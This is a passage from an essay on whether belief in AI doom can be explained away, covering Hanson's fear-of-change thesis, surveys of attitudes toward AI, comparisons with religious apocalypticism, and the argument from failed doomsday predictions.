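Many people who fear AI are enthusiastic about other radical technologies. One of them told Hanson so in a comment on the April post, and said a closer comparison was an invasion by superintelligent aliens. The bioethicist James Hughes is a clear example. He spent fifteen years disagreeing with Nick Agar, who argued that radically enhanced humans would become a hostile alien overclass. In *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans* (2026), Hughes still favors gradual, democratic enhancement, but he now thinks Agar's argument applies to "completely alien machine minds."

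Hanson's theory fits Agar, who also feared changed humans, better than it fits Hughes. Hanson could reply that people who like change in the abstract recoil from the details, as his own audiences did. He could also point to Hughes's subtitle, which calls for a strict immigration policy for machine minds and sounds a lot like othering. But a general fear of change can't explain the difference between Hughes's two opinions.

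Other believers fear almost exactly what Hanson describes. In an interview recorded in August 2025, the computer scientist David Duvenaud put the chance of doom by 2100 at 70–80%, counting the destruction of much of what humanity values as doom. He thinks humans could gradually lose their economic and political importance while culture drifts in directions that are bad for people. Hanson's description doesn't debunk this fear, since Duvenaud agrees with him that drift is coming but disagrees about whether it is a reason for concern.

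### Shared biology and Hanson's later answers

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that a mind's training is a poor guide to what it will want later, just as nobody could have predicted from natural selection that humans would like ice cream or sex with contraception. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, replied that this argument proves too much, because it applies equally to any descendants who change, including human ones, and we would have to prevent them all.

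Some people told Hanson that AIs would change faster. He answered that cultural change should be fast too, and that he doesn't see why clock time matters compared with the rate at which creatures experience events. Clock time matters a good deal to biological humans, who experience events at the old rate. Others said that human desires are less pliable than those of AIs. Hanson sees much less difference between the two, and suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares think culture matters little compared with DNA.

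This is probably the real disagreement. People's views on slavery have changed since Aristotle, but people still enjoy company, dislike pain and love their children. Biology seems to keep some human values stable while culture changes others, whereas an AI has only what its training gave it. That training includes a vast amount of human writing, which supports Hanson's view. He can also argue that shared biology has never stopped humans from massacring each other, so it is better evidence that our descendants will enjoy things we would recognize than that they will leave us alone.

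The ice cream example is also open to question. Falk Lieder, commenting on Hanson's post, argued that such tastes were predictable, since evolution built rough detectors for useful things and new products trigger them. Developers might anticipate similar failures in AIs. Erich Grunewald replied that this explanation doesn't fit poetry, chess or monasticism. If he is right, developers may expect AIs to have strange wants without knowing which ones to guard against.

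Hanson has continued to argue that fear of AI is mostly fear of changed descendants, and he published a post titled "Don't Other AIs" on September 25, 2026. But he has also come to fear one kind of change himself. He now writes often about "cultural drift," his term for changes in values that spread without any test of whether they help a society survive, and has called it a type of change "of which we should be very afraid." He says technology is different because people can try out a tool locally and drop it if it fails, while a change in shared norms is tested only when whole communities thrive or fail.

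This makes his 2023 explanation less damaging to believers. If unvetted changes in values are dangerous, someone who fears AI because it may bring them has a decent reason. Hanson answers that competition would vet AIs, and he has suggested that drift might be fixed soon after AIs replace humans throughout the economy. But competition selects for whatever survives and spreads, which may not include humans.

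### Personality surveys

Surveys can roughly test the explanatory claim. Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano surveyed 402 US adults in June 2023 for *P(doom) versus AI optimism*. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, a randomly chosen group talked to a chatbot for at least ten minutes before answering the questions, while the rest went straight to the questions. People who were more neurotic, lonelier or less familiar with technology were more pessimistic about AI's large-scale effects. Agreeable people and those with better social health, meaning social competence, sociability and self-esteem, were more positive.

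The result for familiarity is what Hanson would predict, since he thinks ignorance increases the fear. But most participants disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world." Two months earlier Hanson had written that seeing the new language models "naturally scares the hell out of most," so either the fear had passed quickly or most people never had it.

Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes towards AI*, gave personality questionnaires to 298 US adults recruited online. Older people and those inclined to believe in conspiracies were more negative about AI, and agreeable people were more positive. Neither the "dark" traits nor neuroticism predicted attitudes once the researchers accounted for the other traits. The result for neuroticism conflicts with Guingrich and Graziano's finding. All the traits, together with age and gender, explained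 14% of the variation in attitudes.

The trait most relevant to Hanson's claim is openness to experience, which includes being adventurous and curious. If people dislike AI because they dislike change, those low in openness should dislike it most. They did, but the correlation was only 0.14, which accounts for about 2% of the variation, and it fell just short of statistical significance once the other traits were in the model. The age difference also fits fear of change, though older people may have other reasons to dislike AI. The link with conspiracy belief seems to reflect distrust of the people in charge more than fear of change.

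Stein and colleagues measured general attitudes to AI rather than belief in extinction, so a person could score as negative because they worried about losing their job or found chatbots creepy. Both teams also sampled the public, and committed believers may be quite different from the public. Someone like Hughes, who wants to enhance the human species, presumably scores high on openness.

Neither survey tested the comparison central to Hanson's argument, between strange AIs and equally strange humans. A researcher could give two groups the same description of a future society, including its unfamiliar values and its treatment of the older generation, but tell only one group that the society's members are machines. If both groups were equally uneasy, that would support Hanson's claim about fear of change. If the group told about machines was more uneasy, Hanson could call it othering, but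 he would still have to rule out that this group doubted the machines would behave as described.

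## Comparisons with religious apocalypse, from 2008 to 2026

In *Apocalyptic AI*, the religion scholar Robert Geraci (2008) compared religious apocalypse with hopes for AI rather than fears of it. He studied enthusiasts such as the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who looked forward to copying human minds into machines. Geraci found that popular books of this kind shared the main elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism, the expectation that the present world will soon end, in religion usually as part of a moral or divine plan. The early believers felt alienated in this world and longed for a heavenly one, where they expected to live in purified bodies. Similarly, the AI enthusiasts were frustrated with bodily life and hoped to become immortal in a virtual world.

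Geraci's account does not fit belief in AI doom well, because someone who thinks AI will kill everyone does not expect a new world or a new body.

James Hughes, the bioethicist who now fears "alien machine minds," added fear to the comparison. In *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats* (2008), he wrote about millenarianism (he calls it millennialism), the expectation that a sudden upheaval will replace the present order with a perfected one. He found it in Chinese peasants who followed rebels claiming to be the coming Buddha, in medieval French peasants who left their fields to follow would-be prophets, and in revolutionary socialism and fascism.

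Hughes thought each form of millenarianism brings its own bias. *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism* (Cannon, 2008) lists the four dangers he named: utopian optimism, apocalyptic pessimism, fatalist passivity and exclusive messianism. Optimists underestimate risks and pessimists overestimate them. Fatalists think the outcome is settled, so they neglect precautions that would work. Messianists rely on a chosen person or group to save everyone. Hughes put Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute in this category because it hoped a small team could build a friendly superintelligence in time to protect humanity from a hostile one.

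Some of these biases raise people's estimates of risk and others lower them, so knowing that somebody has millenarian habits doesn't tell you whether their p(doom) is too high or too low. Hughes wanted people to notice these habits and then estimate the risk more carefully. His chapter appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Nick Bostrom coedited, so he was advising people who worried about extinction rather than dismissing them.

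### How the comparison became an accusation

In his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World," the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen dismissed concern about AI risk, writing that it had become a cult with all the hallmarks of a millenarian one. He also argued that AI is code that people write and control, and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. Only the second argument bears on whether AI is dangerous, because a cult can be right about a machine. The cult accusation may fit a close-knit group that reads the same blogs, but it is a poor description of the thousands of AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk was 5%.

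In *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*, published by Religion News Service in February 2026, Russell Johnson observes that some Christians find talk of the end times reassuring because it testifies to God's power and they are on God's side. Johnson, who helps run the undergraduate religious studies program at the University of Chicago, thinks AI doom talk works in a similar way by making the technology look powerful, inevitable and worth investing in. One of his examples is a Super Bowl commercial in which Amazon's Alexa+ kills the actor Chris Hemsworth in several ways.

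The commercial shows that a company thinks danger can sell AI, but it was a joke, so it is little evidence of why anyone sincerely expects to die. The religious comfort Johnson describes also depends on being on the side of the power that does the destroying. A founder who expects to control a superintelligence might feel something like that comfort, but it isn't available to someone who expects the superintelligence to kill him and his children. Johnson quotes the AI critics Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who say that nearly all doomers consider AI development a net good, but Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote a book arguing that nobody should build superintelligence.

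Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 revived the subject. A month later, the science writer Philip Ball complained in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that journalists had hardly asked where Coxon's and Evan Hubinger's claims came from. Ball thinks the AI industry imposed the story of AI doom on the public. In his view, Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose inventions the rest of us cannot understand, so successfully that the men now seem to believe it themselves.

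That last step makes this a debunking explanation as well as a charge of dishonest marketing. But Ball himself mentions that Bostrom warned of AI in 2014 and that Stephen Hawking did so regularly. Neither of them worked for an AI company, so the industry may have amplified the story, but it didn't invent it. Ball has a stronger point when he objects to the assumption that people who build a technology must know best what it will do.

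### Which parallels fit

Critics commonly point to four parallels with religion: belief in AI doom has prophets, an imminent end, salvation through alignment, and a chosen few.

The comparison with prophets fits loosely. Famous people do warn of a coming end, and many listeners have to take their word for it. Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh (2026), in *Prophetic memory*, go further and argue that AI leaders reenact the habits of the Hebrew prophets, probably without knowing it. One of their examples is a 2017 tweet in which Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, says that people have lost their optimism about the future and that technology can bring it back by creating abundance. A prophet might have said something similar, but so might most politicians, which makes the tweet weak evidence for their argument.

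In *The Hazards of Studying Secular Apocalyptic Thought*, the political theorist Ben Jones (2022) warns against this way of finding religious influence in secular language. He cites a speech in which George W. Bush said that terrorists might "burrow deeper into caves." Two scholars heard an allusion to the Book of Revelation, where the wicked hide in caves from God's wrath. Jones thinks Bush mentioned caves because the Taliban hid in them. He asks how an interpreter could detect a religious influence that the speaker is unaware of, and recommends studying only secular thinkers who refer openly to religious apocalypse. Few of the standard arguments for AI doom would meet that criterion. Instrumental convergence, for example, has no obvious basis in scripture.

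The closest parallel is the belief that the end is near. Coxon said that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Paul Christiano gave a high risk of takeover within three years. Religious believers have also often expected the end within their own lifetimes. If people in general tend to do this, a forecast that the end is near deserves some suspicion whoever makes it. But Yudkowsky deliberately avoids naming dates, and AI forecasters can move theirs when progress speeds up or stalls, which someone who takes a date from prophecy can't easily do.

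Johnson compares AI alignment to religious salvation because both are conditional. Religious prophets say that some people will be spared if they are faithful, and AI researchers say that people will be spared if they align AI. But almost every useful warning is conditional, including secular ones such as a doctor telling a smoker to quit or risk a heart attack. The parallel is stronger for what some believers expect after alignment succeeds. Yudkowsky has described a future in which AI either exterminates humanity or creates a permanent utopia, and the utopia is close to what millenarians expect. However, someone can stop believing in the utopia without changing their p(doom).

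The comparison with a chosen few fits only in part. Hughes's messianism describes the hope that one small, well-meaning team will build superintelligence first, and some AI companies have justified their existence in roughly this way. But the chosen few of a religious apocalypse also survive it, while in the AI version believers die along with everyone else and there is no judgment of the wicked.

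A loose enough template for apocalyptic stories will also fit real dangers. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026), an essay for the Social Science Research Council, lists the stages of such a story, including a crisis, an intervention from above and a utopia. Its secular example of the intervention is a team of scientists who work out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. But asteroids do hit planets, and fitting the template doesn't show that the people who track them are mistaken.

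### Moynihan's reply

In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, the historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan gives the fullest answer to the religious comparison, and he accepts more of it than most defenders of AI safety would. He finds religious echoes on both sides of the AI debate. Late medieval theologians imagined a God of unlimited power whom no human idea of goodness could bind, and they distinguished what God actually does from the far larger range of things God could do. Moynihan compares this distinction to the one between aligned and unaligned superintelligence. He compares people who want AI to advance faster to the Brethren of the Free Spirit, medieval radicals who rejected moral restraint to become divine.

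He then asks what such an origin would prove. The German philosopher Karl Löwith made the classic case against the modern belief in progress in 1949, arguing that it is the Jewish and Christian expectation of history's end in disguise. Both see time as a line that leads toward an ideal goal, and modern people have merely removed God. This would be embarrassing for modern thinkers, who claim to rely on reason rather than inherited doctrine.

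Hans Blumenberg, another German philosopher, replied in the 1960s that Löwith had the history wrong. He argued that belief in progress grew because the apocalypse kept failing to arrive. As people stopped expecting God to end history, they could begin to see it as something they made themselves, through discoveries and inventions that built on one another. But Christianity had taught them to expect an answer to the question of where history as a whole is going. They tried to answer it with the new idea of progress, which was poorly suited to the task because it came from watching knowledge accumulate and could not reveal history's final purpose. Moynihan calls this "reoccupation," because the new idea took over a role that religion had left vacant. The idea's exaggerations are a legacy of the old religion, but its core is still sensible.

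In a passage Jones quotes, Blumenberg also pointed out that Christian eschatology describes an event that breaks into history from outside, while the idea of progress extrapolates from what is already happening. By this test, the argument for AI doom belongs with progress, because it predicts a catastrophe caused by companies that are hiring engineers and building data centers now. Foom is the version that looks most like an event from outside, because it makes the future so unlike the past.

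Moynihan adds his own distinction, that a religious apocalypse completes the moral order of the universe, with the good rewarded and history shown to have had a purpose, while extinction ends that order by removing the only creatures that cared about right and wrong. In a book published in 2020, he argued that human extinction is a distinctly modern idea for this reason, because people had to stop believing that the universe would preserve their values before they could imagine a universe without them.

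This is a good argument against the claim that the two beliefs have the same content. It also makes comfort a less likely cause of belief in AI doom, since extinction offers little comfort. A religious cause is still possible, because a person raised in a culture that expects an ending might keep the expectation and change only what the ending means.

Moynihan now concedes that religious needs can distort otherwise reasonable ideas about extinction, and he suspects that he let them do so at the end of his own book. He calls the idea of existential risk "treacherously well-shaped" to fill the gap left by disappointed religious hopes. He worries most about the belief that an aligned superintelligence would supply a perfect final answer to how everyone should live, and that people should then lock in that answer forever. He also warns that huge imagined stakes can make people rash. But he insists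 that the risks from AI are real. His warning is mostly about what people hope for and what they might do in a hurry, and it gives no particular reason to lower an estimate of the danger.

### The argument from failed predictions

Some people doubt predictions of AI doom because people have predicted the end of the world many times and have always been wrong. This argument relies on the record of failed predictions, whether or not belief in AI doom has religious origins. Ben Landau-Taylor, who writes about industry and society, compiled a long list of such failures in April 2026.

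In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, Landau-Taylor treats religious millenarianism as distinct from secular fears of apocalypse because it expects Christ to bring a utopia, although he finds the effects on believers remarkably similar. His history begins after the First World War, when politicians and writers suddenly feared that new weapons would destroy civilization. The British politician Stanley Baldwin said that air power would wipe out European civilization in the next war. Later generations feared radioactive fallout, mass starvation, exhausted mines, pollution, nuclear winter and a planet too hot to live on. Each time, Landau-Taylor says, careful thinkers showed that something could destroy civilization in principle, and then they or their popularizers leapt to the claim that it would happen soon. He says the public loses interest in each predicted apocalypse after twenty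 or thirty years.

How much should such a record lower one's p(doom)? Suppose somebody collects 200 predictions of doom, all of which failed. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of success on the next try from the number of past tries. It starts by treating every possible success rate as equally likely, which amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. With no real successes, it gives

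$$P(\text{next prediction comes true}) = \frac{0+1}{200+2} = \frac{1}{202} \approx 0.5\%.$$

Half a percent is far below Hubinger's 10%, though still quite high for the death of everyone. But the rule assumes that the predictions are all alike, and a collection of 200 would surely mix sermons with computer models. If a critic counts only predictions about a specific technology that people were building, and finds ten, the same rule gives 1 in 12, or about 8%. Nobody has a neutral way to choose between these lists, and the estimate depends mostly on that choice.

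The philosopher Neil Levy suggests telling predictions apart by how the people who believe them live and gather evidence. His *Dreaming of the end of the world* (Uehiro Oxford Institute, 2024) cites an Ipsos poll from May 2012 in which one in seven people around the world said the end was near, and 8% named that December, when the Mayan calendar reset. Hardly any of them seem to have taken out large loans that they expected never to repay. Levy concludes that they didn't really believe it, and he suspects that some people enjoy predictions of climate breakdown in the same way. Climate scientists differ in how they live and how they gather evidence. Coxon looks sincere by the first standard because he gave up his job, but members of doomsday sects have given up their houses, so how people gather evidence matters more. Belief in AI doom does worse than climate science by that second standard,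 because it has no comparable history of models that made successful predictions.

The failed forecasts Landau-Taylor cites also differ from one another. The forecast that overpopulation would cause mass starvation and collapse in the 1970s was wrong. The forecast that a full nuclear war would end civilization is untested, because nobody has fought one. Pollution became less deadly partly because, as Landau-Taylor says, most wealthy countries required factories to clean up. Some of the people who called for those rules had exaggerated the danger, but they weren't wrong to call for them. Johnson mentions the prophet Jonah, who announced that Nineveh would be destroyed. His warning led the people of Nineveh to repent, so God spared the city and the prediction did not come true.

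The argument has a further problem with extinction, because if a prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be here to add it to the list. Anyone who looks at the record will find only failed predictions of extinction, whether extinction was always very unlikely or humanity has been lucky. This problem doesn't apply to forecasts of famine or social collapse. Billions of people would have survived those events and recorded them, so the failure of those forecasts is evidence that forecasters of disaster tend to exaggerate.

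Some philosophers would say that a record of failed predictions is evidence even when the predicted event is human extinction. A man who survives a firing squad because all fifty marksmen miss couldn't have observed any other result, but he would still be right to suspect that they missed on purpose. Similarly, if each of 200 predicted extinctions had had a 5% chance of happening, humanity would have had about a 1 in 30,000 chance of surviving them all. Whether survivors may reason this way is disputed. If they may, they can conclude that most of the predicted extinctions had much less than a 5% chance of happening, but they learn about AI only if the prediction about AI is like the others.

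Scott Alexander criticized the simplest version of the argument in a 2024 blog post about what he called the "coffeepocalypse." People had pointed out that rulers once feared coffee would ruin society, and that nothing terrible happened. Alexander was baffled that anyone thought this was relevant to AI, since people have also worried about things that did happen, and he saw no reason AI should resemble coffee rather than one of those. A single false alarm proves only that false alarms occur, which nobody denied. He is right about coffee, but Landau-Taylor's version is harder to dismiss because he describes a pattern and a mechanism behind it. Landau-Taylor also says that each prediction should be considered on its technical merits. The step from "possible" to "soon" is a weak point in many arguments for AI doom, and believers can only answer it with evidence about how fast AI is improving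 and how well people can control it.

### What a survey found about belief in the end of the world

If belief in AI doom is a disguised form of religious belief in the apocalypse, people who hold it might be expected to think like religious believers in the end times. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, but Matthew Billet and three fellow psychologists came close in *End of world beliefs are common, diverse* (2026). They developed a questionnaire in six pilot studies with 2,079 people in the US and Canada, then gave it to 1,409 American adults in a study whose hypotheses and analysis they had registered in advance. Those adults were Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people.

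The questionnaire measures five things: how soon people think the end will come, whether humans will cause it, whether a divine or supernatural force will, how much control they feel they have over it, and whether it will be good or bad. Nearly a third of the Americans expected the world to end in their lifetime. Billet told DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that some people take the end of the world to mean extinction, some the collapse or transformation of civilization, and some the destruction of the Earth.

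Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, reports that evangelicals and Muslims scored high on belief that the end of the world will have a divine cause, and tended to see it as a step toward something better. Nonreligious people scored very low on both and expected the end to come later than the religious groups did. So secular Americans in general differ from these groups in what kind of ending they expect and when, not only in whether they think God will cause it.

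Billet and his colleagues then randomly assigned each person to one of five categories of global risk (economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological) and asked how serious those risks were and what measures they would support to prevent them. People who thought humans would cause the end saw the risks as more serious. Those who expected a divine cause were less willing to support extreme measures, such as martial law or spending a massive share of the national budget. Believers in AI doom blame human engineers and often want drastic action, so they look more like the first group. However, people who welcomed the end were also more willing to support extreme measures, a result the psychologists say they find puzzling.

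People who felt that the end was near tended to see global threats as more severe, even after the psychologists controlled for neuroticism, conservatism, conspiratorial thinking and religious fundamentalism. This gives critics some support too, because if a general sense of doom makes every danger look worse, some people may be worried about AI for reasons that have little to do with AI. But the data are correlational, and the cause could run the other way. Somebody who has good reason to fear nuclear war or AI may conclude that the end is near.

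The study's evidence about AI is also limited. Technology was only one of the five categories, so about 280 people answered questions about it, and the category included disinformation as well as AI. Billet did not ask anyone for a p(doom) or single out people who already believed that AI would destroy humanity.
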